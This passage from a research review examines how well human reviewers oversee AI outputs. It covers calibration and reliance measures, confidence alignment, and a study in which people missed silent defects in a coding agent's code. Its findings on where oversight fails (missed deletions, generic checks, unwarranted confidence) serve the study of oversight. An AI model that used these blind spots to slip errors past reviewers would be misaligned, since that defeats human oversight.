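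Guo, Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

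A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker who already had the AI's advice would have gained little from the participants' answers. The study could therefore hardly have found complementarity, where the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, however well people used the advice.

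The ideal score is hard to estimate because, when every item is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on that exact item. In their main analysis, Guo, Wu and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could predict them, which makes the estimate too high. They reached the same conclusions after grouping similar items, which makes the estimate too low. The method also assumes that people choose between two answers, so it does not cover someone who combines them into a third.

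### How studies define reliance

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, under which any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and the remaining two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

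The choice of definition greatly changes the over-reliance rate. Under the traditional view, our reviewer over-relied on 165 of the model's 220 wrong answers, or 75%. Schemmer and colleagues count only right answers given up for wrong ones, which gives 70 out of 125, or 56%. A formula in the review's appendix divides those 70 cases by all 350 disagreements, which gives 20%. A reader who compared "over-reliance rates" across papers could mistake these differences in definition for differences between people.

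Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 10 reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 reported relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight asked people how confident they were, but the review classes these ratings as a measure of perception and lists no measure that compares confidence with accuracy. The studies also differ greatly from AI oversight, since 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the measures assume a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks.

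*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes a broader framework for judging whether a person and an AI system are ready to work together. Its four groups of measures cover the quality of decisions, the use of advice, harm, and learning over time. Organisations could calculate most of these measures from ordinary logs of first answers, AI outputs and final decisions. The harm and learning groups add the most to the measures above. They include how often reviewers escalate a case or reverse an earlier decision, whether they escalate when the rules require it, and whether they keep good habits when the model changes. The paper reports no new experiment.

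It does include a measure of confidence, the "calibration gap", which is the average distance between stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). This is not calibration as defined here. Our reviewer scores 0.245 with her overconfident ratings. If her ratings matched her true accuracy at each confidence level, she would score 0.294, which is worse. If she claimed certainty every time, she would score 0.21, the best of the three. An organisation that trained its reviewers to shrink this gap would teach them to overstate their confidence, so it should use ECE or the Brier score instead.

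### Same reliance, different confidence

Suppose two reviewers give the same first and final answers as ours. Both have a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 44%, and both end up right on 235 of the 350 disagreements, or 67%. On the disagreements, one always states 60% confidence and the other 95%, so the first is 7 points underconfident and the second is 28 points overconfident.

The difference matters to the manager from the earlier example, who gains one unit by acting on a right answer and loses four by acting on a wrong one. The manager therefore acts only when confidence is above 80%. The manager would set aside all 350 of the first reviewer's answers and lose nothing. Acting on all of the second reviewer's answers would lose 4 × 115 − 235 = 225 units. Measures of reliance based on answers alone cannot distinguish these two reviewers.

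Calibration has the opposite weakness. Suppose a reviewer accepts everything and reports the model's confidence as their own. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated, so the pair's ECE is zero, even though the reviewer corrects none of the 220 errors. The manager learns nothing from the review beyond what the model's output already showed.

### Which measures to report together

The following table compares five ways of reviewing the same 1,000 answers:

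| Reviewer | Pair accuracy | Correction rate | Harmful override rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our reviewer, stated confidence | 79% | 25% | 6% | 0.13 |
| Our reviewer, relabelled confidence | 79% | 25% | 6% | 0 |
| Accepts everything, repeats the model's confidence | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Accepts everything at 95% confidence | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Overrides everything at 95% confidence | 22% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 |

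A reviewer can get a perfect score on any one of the last three columns without being useful. A study of oversight should therefore report the correction rate, the harmful override rate and the pair's calibration together, along with the accuracy of the model and the pair. It should also say whether the pair was overconfident or underconfident, since ECE doesn't distinguish the two, and include AUROC or the Brier score, since ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

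Studies should also report the number of model errors. A correction rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points when measured on 220 errors, but about 10 points when measured on 20. A very accurate model makes few errors, so testing oversight of it requires many more questions or deliberately planted mistakes.

When reviewers can answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers should also report the reviewers' accuracy without AI, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). These measures show whether a reviewer would have missed an error anyway or missed it because of the AI's advice. In the first case, the reviewer needs more expertise or better tools for checking, and in the second, she needs help resisting bad advice.

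## Does a well-calibrated model make a well-calibrated pair?

A well-calibrated model makes a well-calibrated pair if the reviewer adopts the model's confidence as her own and knows nothing else about the answer. If 80% of the answers the model gives at 80% confidence are right, then 80% of the answers she is 80% confident in will be right too. Developers can also often rescale a model's confidence after training, as Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*. But people often don't take a model's figures at face value, and a reviewer with no information of her own would have little to add.

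### Exaggerated confidence can raise accuracy

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately made an adviser overconfident. Participants answered two-option questions on four tasks: matching paintings to art periods, recognising US cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, and guessing a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074) before the researchers changed it.

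Vodrahalli and colleagues first studied how people respond to such advice, and found that they changed their response about half the time. They trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker and another to predict how far. They then searched for the distortion of the advice that would give these simulated people the best final answers. If $c$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed confidence $c'$ is

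$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}, \qquad A = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the advice unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, 60% appears as 80% and 90% appears as 96%, but the recommended answer stays the same. The fitted version had a large $\beta$, so the advice never appeared close to 50%.

The exaggerated advice raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks in the main experiment, which had 50 Americans per task. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the advice raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points overall (8.5 for paintings and 1.7 for cities).

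One of their theoretical examples shows how this can happen. Suppose a person follows advice only if its stated confidence is more than ten points above her own, and when she states 80% she is right 64% of the time. Advice that is right 75% of the time would help her, but she ignores it if it is labelled 75%. If it is labelled 91%, she follows it and her accuracy rises from 64% to 75%. But if she also adopts 91% as her own confidence, she is still overconfident by 16 points.

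The experiment therefore doesn't show that exaggeration improves the pair's calibration. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that confidence in the right answer rose, counting confidence in a wrong answer as negative. But as with the "calibration gap" described earlier, people can score better on this measure by overstating their confidence.

The advice was also generally more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to help. A reviewer whose job is to catch a model's errors would probably catch fewer if the model's stated confidence were higher. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the method can mislead users and is unsuitable for practical use. Still, their result shows that the best confidence figures for a model alone may not be the best ones to show a person.

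### Information only the person has

Even a reviewer who reads the model's figures correctly can have trouble using them. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 claims that passed automated tests and 60% to 100 untested claims. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the first group and 60 of the second are true. But the engineer knows that one set of tests was broken and passed everything, and that 20 of the tested claims relied on it. The model does not have this information. Before seeing the model's figures, she rates herself "confident" or "unsure" about each claim:

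| Type of claim | Model's confidence | Engineer's rating | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed working tests | 80% | Confident | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Passed broken tests | 80% | Unsure | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Untested | 60% | Unsure | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The model's 80% is correct for the tested claims as a whole, but it is 10 points too low for claims with working tests and 40 points too high for claims with broken tests. If the engineer adopts all the model's figures, the pair's ECE is zero, but anyone who acts on a claim with broken tests is still badly misinformed.

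Suppose she decides which claims to accept using only the two confidence ratings. Her best policy here is to accept an "unsure" claim when the model gives it 60% and reject one when the model gives it 80%, although this seems irrational. This policy accepts the untested claims and rejects the ones with broken tests, which gives 144 right decisions out of 200. The best policy that treats higher confidence as a better sign gives 140.

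In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that this problem is general. They call a decision-maker rational if higher confidence, whether her own or the model's, never makes her less willing to act. There are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated, the decision-maker's own confidence is a reliable guide on average, and every rational policy is still worse than the best possible policy. This can happen even if the model's probability is the best estimate possible from its information.

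The theorem covers people who reduce what they know to a level of confidence. It applies better to a reviewer with a vague sense that something is wrong, or a manager who sees only the two ratings, than to an engineer who remembers *why* she is unsure and can reject the 20 claims without the model's figures.

### Aligning the model with the person's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning the model's confidence with the person's. Alignment means that if the model and the person are each at least as confident in one group of claims as in another, the first group is true at least as often. The example violates this because, among the claims the person marks "unsure", 60% are true when the model's confidence is 60%, but only 40% are true when it is 80%.

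One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The system would record the engineer's rating first and then display 90% for the tested claims she is confident about, 40% for the tested claims she is unsure about, and 60% for the untested ones. She could then accept every claim above 50% and make all 144 right decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment some rational policy is always optimal, and that small violations cause only small losses.

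For this to work, the reviewer must state her confidence before she sees the model's, and the developer needs enough claims with known answers at every level of her confidence.

The 2023 paper tests the idea on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. On the cities task, where alignment was almost perfect, people with advice scored slightly higher than the advice alone (84.7% against 84.4%, measured by how well confidence separated the two possible labels). On the other three tasks, the advice alone scored higher. The support is weak because people came within 0.1 points of the advice on the census task, which had the worst alignment, but fell 4.7 points short on the much better aligned paintings task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also urge caution because the results compare different tasks.

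Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran a direct test with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round of a card game, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The participant then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise the guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated by design, but the researchers biased which cards people saw to change the alignment. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in the worst-aligned group, and 10 and 6 in the other two.

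When people's first guess was not the best bet, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best bet at least 15 percentage points more often. The AI's calibration can't explain this advantage, because its measured ECE was lowest in the worst-aligned group (0.036, compared with 0.090 and 0.055).

However, biasing the cards also changed what people knew, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw the same kinds of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's figures adjusted to improve alignment. The adjustment cut the largest violation from 20 points to 12 but raised the rate of best final guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence for even that gain was weak among people whose first guess was not the best bet. The highest accuracy a rational player could reach also barely differed between groups, so the theorem explains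 little of the 15-point effect.

Alignment might help more over time, because it leaves people less to learn. A person with four levels of confidence, using an AI with twelve, may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 48 combinations. Under perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-offs on the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives bounds on the total loss compared with the best policy. Without alignment, the worst-case loss over $T$ decisions grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{B}|\,T}$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ are the numbers of confidence levels for the person and the AI. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps the loss to the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,T \log T}$, however many levels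 the AI uses.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms on records from the earlier studies, so the result does not show how fast people learn. The analysis also assumes that the right answer becomes known after every decision, but in scalable oversight, reviewers often never find out what it was.

### No free lunch

Alignment requires data on how the person and the model behave together. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, no rule can safely combine two calibrated opinions without such data. Suppose each party gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a verdict. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there are situations in which it is less accurate than either party alone.

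To see how this can happen, take the 100 tested claims again. The model gives all of them 80%. The engineer, who knows about the broken tests, now states probabilities of her own: 90% for the 80 claims with working tests and 40% for the other 20. Add a second set of 100 claims with the roles reversed, so that the model has the extra information and the engineer gives every claim 80%. Both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 164 of the 200 claims. The table compares three ways of combining them:

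| Source of the final probability | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party alone | 82% | 0 | 0.140 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 80% | 0.08 | 0.130 |
| The more confident party | 80% | 0.08 | 0.152 |
| Past accuracy for each pair of probabilities | 84% | 0 | 0.120 |

The pair goes wrong on the 40 claims where the two parties disagree. One party gives 80% and the other gives 40%, so the average is 60% and the verdict is "true". Only 16 of the 40 are true, because the less confident party is the one with the extra information. Siding with the more confident party leads to the same errors. Checking each party's calibration separately would not expose the problem, since claims given 80% can be true 80% of the time overall but less often when the other party says 40%. The pair can learn this from a record of past disagreements, and using that record makes it better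 than either party alone.

The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, it is always right, so the rule can safely defer to it. This suggests giving one party the decision and letting the other override it only when completely certain, rather than 95% sure, that the decision is wrong.

The theorem applies to accuracy but not to the Brier score. Peng and colleagues note that averaging the parties' probabilities never gives a worse Brier score (mean squared error) than the worse party's. In the example, averaging improves the Brier score but lowers accuracy and spoils calibration. An organisation that passes on a probability therefore has a safer option than one that passes on only a verdict, though the limit on the Brier score does not guarantee calibration.

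Combining judgments can also work when the parties' errors are independent, which is why a majority vote of independent jurors beats a single juror. But when a reviewer has read the model's reasoning, their errors are not independent of the model's.

### What happens to calibration when opinions are combined

A combined prediction can be calibrated for the model's groups of cases but not for the person's. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, this happens because the model and the person pass on different amounts of information.

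In the example, the model treats all the tested claims as one group and correctly gives it 80%. The engineer splits them into two groups and correctly gives one 90% and the other 40%.

Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the model reports its full probability and the person only an answer, since people are usually poor at stating calibrated confidence. They also assume that the person chooses each answer with the probability they privately assign to it. The engineer would therefore answer "true" for 72 of the 80 claims with working tests and 8 of the 20 with broken tests.

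The best possible formula gives the true probability for each combination of model confidence and human answer. Of the 80 tested claims that the engineer calls true, we should expect 72 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.4 = 68 to be true, so the formula gives 85%. For the 20 she calls false, the same calculation gives 60%. Weighted by the number of claims, these average 80%, so the combined prediction is still calibrated for the model's group of tested claims. This always holds because the formula uses all the information in the model's probability.

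The formula fails for the engineer's groups. It gives 85% to all 80 claims that she calls true, including the eight with broken tests, but only about 40% of those eight are true. It can't separate them from the other 72 because the model gives all 80 the same probability and she gives them the same answer, which leaves out the information that made her useful.

In a simulation, the combined prediction had an ECE of zero for the model's groups, but for the person's groups it was 0.09 when the two parties' information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent. The formula is still worth using, since predictions of 85% and 60% are more informative than predicting 80% for everything. To recover the remaining information, we could ask the person several times or calibrate the model separately for each of the person's groups, which is close to what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose.

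The Bayesian formula from Kerrigan and colleagues, which assumes independent judgements, can spoil the model's calibration as well. Suppose the model has already used all the available evidence and correctly gives a claim 70%. The engineer has looked at the same evidence and calls the claim true. In the past, she has called 90% of true claims true and 20% of false claims true. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = 0.91,$$

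which is 21 points too high because it counts the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this formula spoils even a perfect model's probabilities whenever the person's answers are informative.

One study varied how well calibrated an image classifier was and combined its predictions with human labels. On everyday photographs, where people and the classifier see the same picture, the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined predictions. In tests on skin lesions with simulated experts, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined accuracy and calibration when the expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. But the worst-calibrated classifier gave the best combined accuracy when the expert saw the same image as the classifier. Calibrating the model is thus most useful to this kind of pair when the person contributes separate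 information.

### Why routing does not avoid the problem

With routing, each answer keeps the calibration of the person or model that gave it, which seems to avoid these difficulties. Routing still needs a rule for deciding who answers, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this rule makes the fewest errors only if it can identify the cases where the person is more likely than the model to be right.

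Suppose the engineer hand-checks the 20 claims whose tests are broken and gets 19 right, but hurries through the other 80 and gets 56 right. The model calls all 100 true, so it is right on 8 of the 20 and 72 of the 80. An ideal rule would send the 20 to her and the rest to the model, for 91 right answers. A rule that uses only the model's information cannot distinguish the two kinds of claim. Since her average is 75% and the model's is 80%, it sends everything to the model, which gets 80 right.

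More data would not help this rule, because its input lacks the fact that matters. The input could include which tests were broken, but then the model could use that fact too. In general, the more fine-grained the person's expertise, the more of it must be built into the rule, until she may no longer be needed. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system routed sentences by the AI's confidence, so it could not use anything that only the human raters knew. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the person's and the model's answers suits such cases better, since the person at least answers every question.

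### Evidence that the model's confidence matters

None of this means that the quality of a model's confidence is unimportant. Li and Steyvers showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was the most common. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Each person worked with one of five simulated AI systems. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

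| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The fifth AI was much less accurate than the others but helped people as much as the best of them. People could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. If an AI's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, an ideal person would take the AI's answer whenever it was right and use her own judgement otherwise. Assuming people are as accurate on the AI's mistakes as on other questions, this strategy gives an accuracy of 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53 = 84% for the fourth AI and 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 81% for the fifth. The participants came fairly close to both figures. They saw the right answer after each of the 100 trials, so they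 had a chance to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

The experiment is about discrimination, which rescaling a model's confidence does not improve. But discrimination and calibration are hard to separate completely. An AI with an AUROC of 0.50 gives uninformative confidence, and if that confidence varies, it is also miscalibrated.

The same distinction matters for *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto et al., 2025), which compares "well-calibrated" and "poorly calibrated" AI systems but defines both by AUROC. One hundred people each steered pairs of simulated robots and judged which robot had the shorter control delay. They then saw the answer and confidence of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence ratings came from earlier human participants, either those whose confidence tracked their accuracy fairly well (an AUROC of at least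 0.65) or those whose confidence barely tracked it (0.55 or less).

In the analysis of 80 participants, 42.5% of the changes people made with the better AI turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 11.0% did the reverse. With the worse AI, good changes only slightly outnumbered bad ones (28.4% versus 25.6%). A rule that always took the more confident party's answer was also less accurate with the worse AI (70.5% versus 75.0%). The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the paper also gives 64.3% for the same rule with the better AI.

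Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an AI with poor confidence ratings hurts the team, but the evidence for an outright loss is thin. In simulated pairings with the worse AI, the rule did slightly worse than the better member of each pair, but the test statistic (*t* = −1.15) is too small to rule out chance. The changes in people's answers are better evidence that uninformative confidence removes most of the benefit of advice.

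### When calibrating the model helps

Rescaling a model's confidence helps most when a person or rule uses the number directly. A manager who acts on every answer above 80% will make better decisions if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same applies to decisions made with a fixed routing threshold. Rescaling also helps when a formula combines the model's confidence with the judgment of a person who has separate information. In both cases, the model's confidence must already tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

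When a person gives the final answer, calibrating the model fixes only one of the inputs to her judgement. She may ignore a confidence figure that is too low to change her mind, or accept one that is wrong for the particular cases she doubts. She also states the final confidence herself, and it need not match the model's. The pair with a perfectly calibrated model had an ECE of 0.13 only because the reviewer was too sure of the answers she approved.

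How often this happens in practice is unclear. Vodrahalli, Li and Steyvers, Nguyen and their colleagues all asked people for their confidence after the advice, but their main results do not compare that confidence with how often people were right. The distortion that Vodrahalli and colleagues used would work well for such a test because it changes the model's calibration but not the order of its confidence ratings, so its AUROC stays the same. Scoring people's final confidence with and without the distortion would show how much a model's calibration affects the pair's.

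## Do people know when their AI-assisted answers are wrong?

People are usually only a little more confident in their right AI-assisted answers than in their wrong ones. They also tend to be overconfident overall, but this is often true without AI, so a study needs an unassisted group to show that the AI causes the overconfidence.

### Higher scores, similar overestimates

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logic questions from the LSAT, with GPT-4o in a window beside each one. Participants had to prompt it at least once per question. They rated their confidence in each answer on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end estimated how many they had got right. Everyone in the first study used the AI. The second study added a group without AI and promised participants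 a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

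People with AI were no worse at estimating their scores than people without it. The paper's abstract gives a gain of three points from using AI and an overestimate of four, which suggests that confidence rose more than performance, but the more exact figures hardly support this. In the first study, participants scored 3.5 points more than an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, and they overestimated their scores by the same 3.5 points. In the second, AI raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5.

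The ratings for single questions suggest that people may even have been better calibrated with AI. If we read the slider as a percentage, people with AI in the second study averaged about 85% confidence and were right 67% of the time, a gap of 18 points. Without AI, they averaged about 75% confidence and were right 49% of the time, a gap of about 27 points. This comparison is rough because participants were not asked to rate their confidence as a probability.

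*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) treats these experiments as the central evidence that AI can improve people's output while making their self-assessment less accurate, but the control group in the second study doesn't support the claim about self-assessment. A narrower finding has better support. Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, a statistical model that allowed for noise in people's estimates no longer found this effect, although the lowest scorers still had the largest raw overestimates.

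The low AUROC matters more for oversight than the overestimate, because rescaling people's confidence can correct the overestimate but not the AUROC. For 36 of the 246 participants in the first study, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

People may overestimate their scores partly because they overrate the AI. Participants in the first study guessed that GPT-4o alone would get 17.7 questions right, but it averaged 13.7 in 100 test runs. Most did little that could have corrected this impression. About three quarters of their prompts were copies of the question, and 59% described relying heavily on the AI without questioning its answers. In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2).

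### Fluent answers

A language model's internal probabilities contain information about whether its answer is right, but a reader normally sees only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. (Lee uses this term for a different measure.) They also compared how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and called this difference the discrimination gap.

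When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is direct evidence that length, which is one part of fluency, can raise confidence without good reason.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a broader mechanism. Working through a problem normally feels difficult, which prompts people to check their answer, but an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling. Koch adds that people may mistake reading a clear explanation for understanding the subject, which makes them more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. The experiments on length don't test either idea. Testing them would require measuring how hard the task felt, how much people checked, and how well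 they understood the answer.

Closing the calibration gap would not necessarily make readers well calibrated, because they could match a model that is overconfident. In GPT-3.5 results that Steyvers and Peters reproduce from the same research, the model's internal confidence was too high, although it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78.

### Borrowed confidence

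People can also take their level of confidence from an AI system. Li and colleagues had 270 people make income predictions in three stages of 40 questions: alone, with an AI, and alone again. The AI was a simple classifier, not a language model. It was right 80% of the time in the middle stage and stated an average confidence of 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time on their own.

In the middle stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, even though they rated each answer before seeing the AI's prediction for that question. Their accuracy did not change. Over the 40 questions of the last stage, which they answered without the AI, their confidence moved part of the way back but stayed closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Every participant worked with the AI, so practice might explain some of the change, but it would not explain why confidence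 moved back once the AI was gone.

Whether this shift harms calibration depends on how confident the person was to begin with. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and those closest to the AI's confidence tended to have the worst ECE. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and those closest to its confidence had the best ECE. An AI that states lower confidence might therefore help very overconfident users. Exaggerating the AI's confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, could leave most users more overconfident even after they stop using it.

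Ninety of the participants used the AI as an adviser and gave a final answer after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points on their first answers and 3.0 points on their final ones. Confidence of about 80% in the final answers may have been reasonable, because those answers matched the AI's 88% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time. The harm comes when people carry that confidence over to answers they reach alone.

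### Asking for advice

A person's confidence in their own ability might also become a worse guide to the quality of their work once they take advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events such as a camping trip and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after writing each plan. They could use advice written by GPT-4, but the researchers had secretly removed an important step from it. GPT-4 also scored how complete each plan was.

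In the first study, 200 people chose whether to request the advice, and they did so for 81% of the plans. Among those who took it, people with more confidence in their own planning wrote slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined it, more confident people seemed to write more complete plans, but this trend could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two trends was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). It may have arisen because confident people copied less of the advice, which was more complete than what most people wrote themselves.

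The second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not and found no sign that advice changed the link between confidence and completeness. The weaker link in the first study may therefore reflect who asks for advice and how they use it. Both analyses used the confidence people stated before planning, but pair calibration would require their confidence in the finished plan.

The studies show more clearly that people with advice were less likely to include the steps missing from it. In the first study, 15% of the plans written with advice included the step that the researchers had removed, compared with 30% of those written without advice. In the second study, the researchers removed three steps from each set of advice, and participants included 18% of those steps with advice and 25% without. AI reviewers have a similar weakness, since the only errors that all of Litvak's systems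 missed were deletions. A person who reads an AI's review before forming their own view may be least likely to notice what both the report and the review leave out.

AI help can make people either overconfident or underconfident. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support or none, and those with none were the best calibrated. People became overconfident when the AI took over part of the judgement, but underconfident when it took over both judgement and memory. Lowering everyone's confidence to correct for "AI overconfidence" would therefore make the second group's calibration worse.

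### Overseeing a coding agent

In most of these experiments, people could read the whole answer within a minute or two. Reviewing an agent's work is harder because the agent may make many choices that the reviewer never sees. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they oversaw a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

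The study separates three aspects of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how confident people feel and how thoroughly they think they have checked. *Behavioural* oversight is what they do to check the work, such as reading the code or running a test. *Effective* oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Confidence stayed much the same across tasks, and beginners were not correspondingly less confident. The table compares the silent defects that participants fixed with those they did not:

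| | Fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in round 1 (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Average confidence in round 2 (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Average self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. This figure alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because it covers only cases where the AI was wrong. Correct code and code with silent defects looked alike at first, because both passed the checks. If participants left all the correct code intact, they ended up with correct code in 100 of the 143 cases of both kinds, or 70%. Someone who could not tell the two kinds apart should have been about 70% confident in every case, including the faulty ones, and a rating of 4 out of 5 might mean roughly 70%.

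Confidence differed by less than 0.3 points between fixed and unfixed defects, so it would have given a manager very little warning. Self-rated thoroughness was a better guide, especially when the study compared two tasks by the same person. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. A manager might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they were more careful than usual, rather than how confident they are. But finding a defect could itself make people feel more thorough, and fixing it takes time, so neither self-rated thoroughness nor time spent is a clear early warning.

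Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements were less useful, because none of them reliably distinguished successful from failed oversight. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by visible activity could therefore reward the less effective ones.

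### Checks that could not have revealed the defect

Most participants who failed to fix a silent defect had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt stopped:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied only on the automated checks | 6 |
| Further checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
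| A check exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| **Total not fixed** | **43** |

In the 34 cases in the first three groups, no check produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. These may not be the same 34 cases in which confidence was high. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the problem. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

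A passed check deserves more confidence only to the extent that faulty work would have failed it. Suppose that 80% of an agent's functions are correct, and that every correct function passes the engineer's check. If 90% of the faulty ones pass too, the chance that a function is correct after passing is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 82\%,$$

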